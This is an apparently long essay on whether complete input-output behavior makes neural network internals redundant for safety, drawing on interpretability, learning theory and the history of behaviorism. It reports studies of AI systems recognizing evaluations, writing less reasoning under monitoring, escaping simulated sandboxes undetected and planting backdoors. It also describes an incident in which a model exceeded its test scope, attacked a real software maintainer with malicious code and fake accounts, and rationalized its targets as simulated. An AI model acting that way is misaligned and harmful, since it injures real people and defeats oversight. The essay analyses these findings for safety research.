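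To test whether nonlinear networks have the same freedom, Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits. They then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while every training image kept its predicted label. Preserving labels is easier than preserving exact outputs, but they could also scramble the similarities between hidden representations without changing the function at all, for instance by adding hidden units with no outgoing connections. Most of these expanded networks were more sensitive to noise in the weights, as in the linear case. The analysis shows which solutions exist but not how often training finds them, and before its weights were altered, the digit network had learned representations that grouped images by digit.

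Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, argues from symmetries of this kind that a network's function doesn't determine its hidden activations, which depend on the particular choice of weights. Near almost any input, the function of a ReLU network does determine a constant and a linear map that gives each output's sensitivity to each input. Armenta arranges this map in a matrix that is the same for any two networks with the same function near that input, whatever their architectures. The raw numbers in a hidden layer are therefore partly a matter of convention, but reordering or rescaling the units doesn't change what a probe can read from them. In one of Armenta's own tests, hidden activations also beat the matrix at detecting images that attackers had altered to fool a classifier, on all 16 types of attack.

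### Nearly identical outputs

The last hidden layer of a language model is a favorable case. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that calculate the probability of an output y as

p(y|x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y)),

where f(x) is the list of last-layer activations and g(y) is a list of weights for that output. Most language models have this form, with y as the next token. If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every x and y, their last-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear map.

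For any two tokens y and y₀, the table gives log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x), which equals f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)). If f(x) has M entries, then M such equations determine it, as long as the differences between token weights point in M independent directions. Since g is unknown, the table determines f only up to a linear map. Nielsen and colleagues note that models like GPT-2 easily meet this condition on the token weights, because they have about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand activations in the layer. The carrying network does not meet it, because its readout ignores one direction of the hidden layer. In a language model that meets the condition, every direction in the last layer affects the probability of some token, so that layer cannot carry a variable like x₂ without it affecting the output.

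Two language models with the same complete table would thus give the same results for any linear probe of the last layer. It is still an open problem whether a comparable result holds for earlier layers, which researchers also probe and edit.

Real models' outputs never match exactly, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that a close match doesn't guarantee similar internal representations. They measured closeness with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p/p′) weighted by p, where p and p′ are the probabilities the two models give each output. Training a model to predict text minimizes the same quantity, up to a constant, with the true distribution as p.

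The proof constructs two classifiers whose activations form one cluster for each label. In both, every cluster lies close to its own label's weight vector, but the order of the clusters differs between the two models, so different labels are neighbors. Making the weight vectors longer makes both models more confident. This shrinks the probability of neighboring labels toward zero, which removes nearly all the difference between the models' outputs. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the outputs from 0.89 to 0.0001. The activations stayed the same, and their correlation across the two models never rose above about 0.001, even after the best linear alignment.

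Nielsen and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice, with only two activations in the last layer. The cluster for trucks lay between cars and ships in one run, and between cars and horses in the other. The two models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their outputs were not close. The experiment therefore shows only that models with equal loss can have different representations, as Liu and colleagues also found, which is a weaker claim than the theorem.

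KL divergence misses these differences because it gives almost no weight to improbable outputs. Suppose that, for a photo of a cat, one model assigns "spaceship" a probability of one in a million and another assigns it one in a billion. This adds only about 0.000007 nats to the divergence, though the logarithms of the two probabilities differ by 6.9. Those logarithms contain the information about the last layer, and a tester who only samples answers will almost never see such improbable outputs.

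Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined a stricter distance, which compares how the models' log-probabilities vary across inputs and outputs and gives rare outputs as much weight as common ones. They proved that if two models are within ε of each other by this distance, the dissimilarity of their last-layer representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of activations in that layer. With 1,000 activations, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.0005. For the two image classifiers, which had M = 2, the distance had to be below 0.25, but it was about 1.55. On small artificial tasks, wider networks tended to be closer by this distance and to have more similar representations, even when the distance was too large for the bound to guarantee similarity.

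## Whether a complete input-output table would make representations redundant

Suppose researchers did have a network's complete input-output table. A simple argument suggests that, for the purposes of safety, they could then ignore what the network represents:

1. A network can cause harm only through its outputs.
2. The complete table lists every output, or output distribution, of a fixed network.
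3. So for anyone who has the table, the network's internals add nothing about the harm it can cause.

On this argument, internal states cause the outputs but can do damage only through them, and the table already lists the outputs. If two networks with the same table each ran a company's email for a year, they would send the same emails with the same probabilities, whatever either of them represented about the company. The same is true of agents. An agent acts by producing text that other software carries out, and its input at each step includes its earlier outputs and their results, so the table has a row for every step.

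### A table nobody could read

Nobody could store the complete table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, prompts of 100 tokens alone would take up 10⁵⁰⁰ rows. Any version that people can use is therefore a compression, a shorter description from which they can work out at least some of the rows.

The network itself is one such compression. A model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 1.6 × 10¹² bits, and running it on any input produces that input's row. But this helps only with the rows someone thinks to check. To find out whether any prompt would make the model reveal a password, people need a description that covers many rows at once.

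Such a description may leave out internals, as in "The Othello network predicts legal moves," which summarizes a huge number of rows. A longer description that includes them, "The network tracks the board and predicts moves that are legal on the board it represents," may also predict the network's mistakes. If the network represents one square incorrectly late in a game, its illegal moves should be ones that would be legal on the board it represents.

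So even someone who cares only about outputs needs to know which compression best predicts the rows that nobody has checked, and can't learn that from the redundancy argument. Sometimes a summary of behavior predicts well. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared models that shared a base model, a dataset and a training recipe. Their loss on held-out data, a single number calculated from outputs, correlated with the quality of their answers at between −0.38 and −0.88 (negative because a lower loss is better).

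### What a row leaves out

Each row of the table lists an action, such as a bank transfer or a recipe for a coating, but not its consequences. The table would therefore make representations redundant for judging harm only if the reader already knew what every output would lead to. For anyone else, the internals may contain evidence about harm that the output doesn't. Suppose a model recommends a new coating for frying pans, and toxicologists can't tell from the formula whether it is safe, but the model represents it as poisonous. The table lists the recommendation and the model's answer to "Is this coating poisonous?", but that answer may be false, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

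A row also doesn't show whether a false statement was a lie, because an honest mistake can produce the same sentence. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) recounts a similar point, a standard objection to behaviorism due to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. What people are disposed to do depends on a combination of mental states, so different combinations can produce the same behavior. Someone in pain groans, but so does someone who feels no pain and wants to seem in pain.

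A complete input-output table would expose most systems that lie, because a tester could vary who is asking and what is at stake, and look for contexts in which the system tells the truth. Only a system that keeps up the pretense in every possible context would have the same table as one that is sincerely mistaken. As long as neither system is changed, the two would do the same harm. The difference would still matter to anyone retraining them, because correcting a false belief may take different training from removing a wish to mislead.

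### Same table, different learning

Developers rarely leave a network fixed for long. The smallest example of why this matters has two weights:

y = w₂ · w₁ · x.

The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give y = x, so the two networks have the same table. Now train each of them on one example, with input x = 1 and target t, using the loss ½(t − y)². Write e for the error t − y. A gradient step of size η adds ηe·w₂ to w₁ and ηe·w₁ to w₂. Multiplying the new weights together shows that their product has changed by

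ηe(w₁² + w₂²) + η²e²w₁w₂.

For small steps, the second term hardly matters. The factor w₁² + w₂² is 1 + 1 = 2 for the first network and 100 + 0.01 = 100.01 for the second, so a step of the same size moves the second network's output about 50 times as far. With a target of 2 and a step size of 0.001, the first network's output goes from 1 to 1.002 and the second's from 1 to 1.100.

*Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this network with any number of inputs. If both layers have the same learning rate and the steps are very small, the difference between the squared sizes of the two layers' weights stays constant during training. An initial imbalance therefore persists and helps determine whether the network learns in the lazy or the rich regime.

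With two inputs, the imbalance affects what the network learns as well as how fast it learns. Let y = a(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂). One network starts with a = 1 and u = (1, 0), and the other with a = 0.1 and u = (10, 0), so both output x₁. If we train each in very small steps until it outputs 2 for the input (1, 1), the first computes about 1.65x₁ + 0.35x₂. The second reaches 2 almost entirely by increasing a, and computes about 2.00x₁ + 0.0003x₂. For the input (0, 1), which never appeared in training, their outputs are 0.35 and 0.0003. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the original table and the training example, because they were the same for both networks.

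*Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization* (2022) describes a method that uses this freedom to speed up training by moving a network's weights to a different setting with the same function. In multilayer networks, the method reduced both the number of passes over the data and the total computing time.

The evidence from language models is less clear. The models in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* had similar losses but differed in how well they learned new tasks. However, they also had different input-output tables, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their internals.

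### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a trait from training data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly available models. In one version, they told a "teacher" model to love wolves and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything besides numbers and separators, then trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about wolves.

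Nief and colleagues then asked the student about its favorite animal in 50 ways, 100 times each. Before training, 8.9 percent of its answers mentioned wolves. After training, up to 50.4 percent did when the prompt began with the model's default introduction, which identifies it as Qwen. When the introduction called it ChatGPT instead, in both training and testing, the figure reached 97.9 percent.

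These figures depend heavily on how the training works. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex the addition can be. With the default introduction, the share of wolf answers was 1.0 percent at rank 2, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 10.3 percent at rank 512. Subliminal learning disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. It mostly disappeared when they left out the introduction at testing, where the share at rank 32 was 12.9 percent. They conclude that the effect is a fragile artifact. That conclusion may not apply to the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most consistently, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

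The trained student's table would show its fondness for wolves, so subliminal learning isn't a case of two networks with the same table. The difficulty is predicting, from the student's table before training, how training on the numbers will change the student. Reading the numbers doesn't help, because they contain no reference to wolves. The effect depends on a wolf-loving model having produced them and on how the training procedure changes the student's weights. The starting model had the same table at every rank, yet the results ranged from 1 to 50 percent.

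Experiments on the internals did explain why the introduction mattered. In students trained to prefer cats or eagles, Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA addition on only while the model processed the word "Qwen", and this restored most of the effect. Switching it on everywhere except at that word restored very little of it.

### Fractured and entangled representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied networks whose complete input-output table fits on a screen. Each network takes the position of a pixel and outputs its color, so a picture of 256 × 256 pixels shows its output for all 65,536 inputs. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose their favorites from a set of 15 pictures and an evolutionary algorithm produced variations on them. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.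 Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network to a standard layered form, replaced its weights with random ones and trained it for 100,000 steps to draw the same picture, and the resulting skull looks identical to the original.

Each hidden unit also has an activation for every pixel, so you can view it as a picture too. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth, and there are only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network is a patchwork of many more patterns, and symmetry appears only at the output.

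Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. Changing some single weights in the evolved network opens the skull's mouth or makes it wink, while changing any weight in the trained network just distorts the picture. They call the trained network's representation fractured, because it draws the two halves of the face by separate means, and entangled, because changing one part disturbs others that should be independent. They found the same contrast with images of a butterfly and an apple.

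Kumar and colleagues expect networks like the trained one to be worse at learning new things. Varying the weights supports this only indirectly, because it shows which pictures each network produces when its weights change slightly, and they did not train both networks on a new task. The evolved networks are also unusual, because people repeatedly chose the ones that produced interesting variations.

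Their evidence from language models is behavioral. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. A complete input-output table for GPT-3 would include those errors. GPT-4 doesn't make them, but its correct answers don't show whether it has one procedure for counting or several that all work.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to produce more orderly internals directly. As a network learns its task, a second network learns to compress its activations, and training also pushes the first network toward activations that compress well. A network trained this way drew almost the same butterfly as an ordinary one but had more regular internal patterns. In a separate test on division modulo 97, where whole numbers wrap around to 0 after 96, the best version of the method reached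 99 percent accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth as many steps as training with weight decay alone. The arithmetic result is better evidence that how a network is organized internally affects its learning, although the networks in that test did not start with identical input-output tables.

### Block's lookup-table machine

Block wanted to show that two systems could have the same actual and possible behavior even though only one of them is intelligent. He imagined programmers who write down every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine could chat sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block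 concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking.

On a rough estimate, Block's machine would need to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested adding a requirement that an intelligent system avoid searches that grow exponentially. Block points out that this is a condition on internal processing, which concedes his main point. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies differently, arguing that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

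The machine is not a counterexample to the redundancy argument, whether or not it is intelligent. Suppose the programmers copy a skilled con artist instead of Aunt Bertha. The machine has no beliefs or desires, but it sends its victims the same messages as the con artist would, and they lose the same amount of money.

The con artist and the machine behave differently once the hour is over or somebody tries to change them. After an hour, the machine has no responses left. If the programmers delete one of its scams, the others stay the same, whereas a con artist who finds that one trick has stopped working may revise the rest. Someone who knew which of the two they were dealing with could predict these differences, but they could not do so from the table for the first hour.

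### A table of training histories

A behaviorist can answer the two-weight example with a bigger table. Each row specifies a training history D as well as an input x, and its entry is the network's output for x after training on D. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) now have different tables, because in the row for a single training step toward a target of 2, their outputs are 1.002 and 1.100.

The bigger table in effect treats the network and its training procedure as one larger machine, with the training data as part of its input. Under Myhill and Nerode's idea, two settings of this machine's weights are equivalent if no further training or input would ever make their outputs differ. The weights (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) are equivalent if both layers learn at the same rate, so anyone who cares only about outputs can ignore the difference between them. The redundancy argument therefore still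 holds for the bigger table, because by construction the table includes everything that could affect a future output.

This table would be far larger. There are 10 to the power of 5 million possible training histories of 10,000 examples, each 100 tokens long, and checking a single row takes a training run. Compression therefore matters even more here, and facts about representations are good candidates for it. For example, if a network already represents a variable that doesn't affect its output, it will probably be quick to learn any task that needs that variable.

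The bigger table isn't purely behavioral either, because a training history has to specify the procedure as well as the data, and procedures refer to internals. For example, the rank in LoRA limits how training can change the network's weight matrices. Similarly, if the two layers learn at different rates, (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) are no longer equivalent. Block makes a similar point against behaviorists who define intelligence by what people could do with unlimited memory. Their definition has to distinguish memory from the mechanisms that process language, and a behaviorist isn't entitled to that distinction. A behaviorist about networks could allow only one standard training procedure, but the table would then leave out what happens under any other.

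### Which alignment questions the table answers

For a fixed network, the ordinary table would show whether any input leads to a given output. It would reveal a secret phrase that triggers sabotage, or a model that behaves well only when the prompt looks like a test. It would also rule out many hypotheses about goals. For example, an agent that seeks coins and one that runs to the right have different tables, because in some rows the coin is on the left.

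A complete input-output table wouldn't distinguish between two goals that would select the same action in every situation, or show whether a falsehood that the system maintains in every context is a lie. It wouldn't list information that the network represents but never reveals, or mark which outputs are harmful when people can't judge for themselves. It also wouldn't determine how the network will change with more training. Two systems that differ only in a goal they never act on will do the same harm while their weights stay fixed, but a developer has good reason to want to know which is which before training them further.

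## What a finite number of behavioral tests can establish

Real testers see only a tiny part of the complete input-output table and have to infer the rest. In the simplest case, a tester runs n independent trials, drawn at random from the situations in which people will use the system, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

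(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.03 percent. Hoeffding's inequality would give a looser bound of about 1.2 percent for the same tests, because it doesn't use the fact that none of them failed. A rate of 0.03 percent would still mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion uses would take about 3 billion tests without a failure. Whether 300,000 failures are tolerable depends on what they are, since clumsy translations do much less harm than fraudulent bank transfers.

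The bound holds only if use resembles the tests. If no kind of input is more than r times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most r times the rate in testing, and the bound becomes 3r/n. With r = 10, the same 10,000 clean tests allow up to 3 million failures in a billion uses. If 1 percent of uses are of a kind that the tests left out, no finite r exists, and all 10 million of those uses could fail.

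Testers can also search for failures instead of sampling at random. If skilled attackers search hard and find no failure, that is often better evidence than finding none in the same number of random prompts. But it doesn't give a bound on the failure rate like 3/n, because the attackers' prompts aren't independent draws from the situations the system will face.

### Tests that a system can recognize

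If a system can tell tests from ordinary use, its failures may be concentrated where nobody is testing. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states this problem formally. An evaluation regime E is a finite testing protocol, such as a benchmark, under which only a finite set of interactions, H_E, can occur. A hypothesis θ specifies how the system acts in every possible interaction, including those outside H_E. The system also receives a signal Z, which can be anything it observes that correlates with the regime, such as prompt format. The paper calls a system evaluation-aware if its actions depend on Z, even if it has no concept of a test.

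Two hypotheses are indistinguishable under E if they give the same probability to every record the tester could collect. A system's indistinguishability set contains all the hypotheses indistinguishable from the true one. Repeating the tests any number of times doesn't make this set smaller.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- The tester observes behavior only in H_E.
- The possible hypotheses include some in which the system's actions depend on the signal.
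- At least two hypotheses agree throughout H_E but diverge outside it.

No behavioral test under E can therefore tell those two hypotheses apart. The probability of a record is the product of the tester's probability for each input and the system's probability for each action, averaged over the possible signals. Each factor has the same value under both hypotheses, so each record has the same probability under both.

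The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption and doesn't need the signal. An agent that seeks coins and one that runs to the right are indistinguishable in levels where the coin is at the right-hand end, although neither responds to signs of a test. The signal matters because it gives a reason to expect the differences to show up in real use.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent that has to cross a grid without touching lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half of the layouts in deployment. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. A third also tries to take few steps, and it takes a risky shortcut when it detects few guardrails. If all three pass every test, each gets a 3/n bound of 0.3 percent on its failure rate, even though two of them are unsafe in about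 half of the deployment layouts. Testing another 1,000 layouts with guardrails would tighten the bound without distinguishing the agents, but a few layouts without guardrails would probably expose both unsafe ones.

The theorem limits what testers can infer from good behavior. It doesn't show that any given model behaves differently outside tests, or how likely that is. Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result and acknowledges that knowledge of how a system generalizes could rule out some hypotheses that fit the tests. To show that a model can behave differently under evaluation, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning to make a small open language model's policy depend on signs of evaluation.

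Santos-Grueiro also derives a bound that suggests a partial remedy. Let R be the regime, either testing or use, with equal probability, and let Z now cover everything the system can observe. Since the system can respond to the regime only through Z,

V ≤ √(2·I(Z;R)),

where V is the largest difference between testing and use in the probability of any set of actions. If the system's observations carry no information about the regime, its behavior can't differ between the two. The requirement is very strict, though. To guarantee that failures are at most 0.03 percentage points more common in use than in testing, I(Z;R) would have to be below about 0.000000045 nats, while a perfect signal carries 0.69. This is a worst case, because a system that ignores the signal will behave consistently however strong the signal is.

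### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can add one to a classifier so that testers without the secret key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, the codes that software companies use to prove that an update is theirs. Roughly, the altered model checks whether the input contains a valid signature, which nobody can feasibly forge without the key. A complete table of the model's inputs and outputs would include its response to every trigger, but no efficient search without the key would find those rows.

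Reading the weights doesn't always help. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some restricted types of network and under a further cryptographic assumption, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the whole network and its training data. Researchers later extended undetectable backdoors to other networks, including language models, and found that defenders can sometimes neutralize a backdoor they cannot detect. These results concern deliberate sabotage by someone who controls training, and they give no reason to think that ordinary training hides behavior this well.

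### Evaluation awareness in current models

Outside Santos-Grueiro's formal definition, evaluation awareness usually means a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested, whether or not this changes its behavior. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization that examines leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

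In 96 percent of runs in one pre-deployment test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This figure doesn't measure how often the model concluded that it was in a test, or whether it behaved differently than it would in ordinary use.

Other evidence does show an effect on behavior. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was watching. Counts based on written reasoning may also miss some awareness, because models can do more and more without writing anything down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The limit was about 6 minutes for models that AISI had tested earlier.

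Anthropic also uses internal evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviews transcripts of automated behavioral audits, and a judge scores them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three slightly older models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The criticism is fair because a choice shaped by awareness might be a refusal to do harm or merely a remark that the task looks artificial. Unless that effect is also measured, the percentage can't be used to correct a failure rate from the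 same audits.

Developers can gather evidence from real use by monitoring a system after its release, but they will record only the failures that their monitors catch. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the most weakly protected sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by a pre-release Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated steps.

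### Replaying an incident

A test that finds a failure is more conclusive than one that doesn't, because it shows that the system can fail in that way. Testers can then vary the circumstances to find out why. AISI did this after an incident in July 2026, when it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cybersecurity safeguards were turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

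During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were simulated parts of the exercise. That suggests an innocent explanation, that the model lacked evidence they were real. If so, better evidence should have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's transcript with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet connection was real. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the results of its actions, or asked it about the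 maintainer and the scope of the task.

After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions, which gave it facts from which it could have worked out that the attack was wrong. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" as well usually stopped it, though it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models compared also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

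These results are strong evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked information. Järviniemi and colleagues also ruled out a lack of general capability as the explanation for the model's bad arguments. They listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, the model cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers who use such assistants also have these files. Mythos 5 gave more of these justifications than less capable Anthropic models did. All the invalid justifications supported treating the maintainer as simulated, which would have let the model continue its task.

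Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive is probably to complete the task, though they describe their evidence for a cause in training as indirect. The replay also does not show what the model represented during the attack. It might have represented the maintainer as real and attacked anyway, or it might have represented the maintainer as simulated while working on the task and as real when answering questions. Both explanations fit the attacks and the answers, but they suggest different repairs.

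To find out how common such attacks are, the researchers also tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, while GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never did. The two zero scores may not be equally reassuring, because Opus 5.5's written reasoning for not attacking was mostly about harm or the limits of the task, while GPT-5.5's was mostly about practical obstacles, which might be absent in other settings.

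A model's beliefs about its setting can distort these rates in either direction. A model that believes its targets are simulated may attack more readily than it would in reality. This complicates the result for GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89 percent of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results. A model that suspects its alignment is being tested may hold back. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2 percent of runs, and the newer Anthropic models, which attacked far less, raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not determine whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at recognizing the test.

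## How psychology moved from behavior to mental representation

For most of the twentieth century, psychologists could study minds only from the outside, and many thought this was enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes psychological behaviorism as a research program that explains human and animal behavior by external stimuli, responses, learning histories and reinforcements. A reinforcement is an event, such as getting food, that makes an animal more likely to repeat what it just did.

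### Skinner's case against inner causes

In a 1953 chapter, available as the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Why Organisms Behave* (2014), B. F. Skinner, the most influential behaviorist, questioned the value of explaining behavior by inner states. He did not deny that such states exist. He described drinking a glass of water as the last of three links in a chain: an outside event, such as a day without water, causes an inner condition, thirst, which leads to drinking. Skinner asked what mentioning thirst adds to the explanation.

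People usually infer thirst from one of the other links. If they infer it from the drinking, "he drinks because he is thirsty" describes the drinking twice. If they infer it from the day without water, they already have the fact that predicts the drinking. Thirst also doesn't help someone who wants to make a person drink. They still need to know how to make him thirsty, and the methods (withholding water, salting his food, making him sweat) all act on him from outside.

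Skinner also argued that if deprivation determines thirst and thirst determines drinking, then deprivation determines drinking, and psychologists can study that relation directly. A table that lists a network's output for every training history rests on the same idea. Skinner worried, too, that inner causes make people stop looking too soon. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*, he wrote that an inner cause is "no explanation of behavior until it has itself been explained". Someone who says that a man stole bread because he was hungry still has to find out why he was hungry.

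But Skinner conceded that independent information about thirst would be better than a record of the past, because it would predict drinking from the person's present condition alone. He objected that such information was "seldom, if ever, available" and that nobody could alter the relevant neural processes directly, both of which were limits of the technology of 1953.

### Latent learning

The best-known experiments against the behaviorists used rats in mazes. In 1929, Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with six choice points. One group found food at the end every day and gradually made fewer errors. A second group found no food there for six days, though Blodgett fed them later in their cages, and their errors hardly fell. They first found food there on the seventh day, and over the next few days their errors dropped much faster than the first group's had. A third group,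 which first found food on day three, improved just as suddenly.

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with 14 choice points and added a control group that never found food. The experimental group found food from day 11 onward. On day 12, these rats made about as few errors as rats that had found food from the start. Psychologists call this latent learning because the rats had learned something their behavior barely showed until they had a reason to use it.

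Tolman and Honzik could tell from a rat's behavior that it had learned a maze, without recording anything from its brain. A rat that has explored the maze for ten days without food and a rat that has never seen it may both take many wrong turns, but once there is food at the end, only the first improves overnight. Myhill and Nerode distinguished the states of an automaton in the same way, by whether some further input would lead to different outputs. In the maze experiment, that further input was a day with food.

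Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt found more specific evidence with a Y-shaped maze, even though Spence worked in the stimulus-response tradition, which explained behavior by learned links between stimuli and responses. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* describes him as perhaps the most prominent animal psychologist in that tradition. The right arm of the maze led to water and the left arm to food. During a week of training, the rats were neither hungry nor thirsty. They made four runs a day, two to each side, and went back to a cage with other rats after each run. Spence and Lippitt then made some of the rats hungry and the others thirsty. On the first trial, the hungry rats went left more often than right, and the thirsty rats went right more often than left. Both groups had the same training, so a fixed habit of turning one way could not explain both results.

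But rats do not always store what they pass. Spence and Lippitt trained thirsty rats, and when they later made these rats hungry instead, the rats kept going to the side with the water.

Textbooks often present latent learning as the refutation of behaviorism. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and found several persistent errors. The textbooks state that the experiments prove learning needs no reinforcement, that behavioral theories could not account for the results, and that a map in the rat's head is the only explanation. They also wrongly attribute to Skinner the view that learning requires reinforcement.

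Behaviorists could reply that being taken out of the maze may itself be a mild reward, and that rats may tire of blind alleys and so practice the correct path more often. A follower of Skinner could also say that the rat's history includes its unrewarded runs, and that this history and its present hunger together determine where it goes. That answer is hard to refute, but it leaves open which parts of the history matter. If we suppose instead that the rat has learned that food is on the left, we can identify those parts and predict what the rat will do when it is hungry, when it is thirsty, and when someone moves the food.

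A rat can know that food is on the left without having a map. Tolman introduced the phrase "cognitive map" in a 1948 article, and the most map-like behavior he described came from the sunburst maze. Rats first learned a roundabout path to food. The experimenters then blocked that path and opened many new ones that fanned out from the start, and some rats chose the one that led straight to the food's location. Delmore (2024), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, points out that a visible lamp shone on that location during both training and testing, so the rats could have headed for the light. Kim, in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, reports that several later studies failed to reproduce the result.

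Delmore argues that Tolman never meant the map as a real internal representation. Tolman hardly mentioned it again, and in 1959 he still called his inner variables "merely an aid to thinking". Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl complained in 1954 that the maps were metaphors that covered gaps in the theory. This is good evidence of what Tolman intended, but it doesn't change the results of the latent learning experiments. Those experiments provided strong evidence that rats store information they are not yet using, but didn't establish what form that information takes.

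### Chomsky's objection

*A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (Chomsky, 1959) is often credited with ending behaviorism's dominance. Chomsky had no objection to studying the relation between inputs and outputs. He wrote that without independent evidence from the brain, anyone who studies the causes of behavior has only the record of inputs and the present response, and has to look for the function that connects them. He regarded this as an undisputed definition of the problem.

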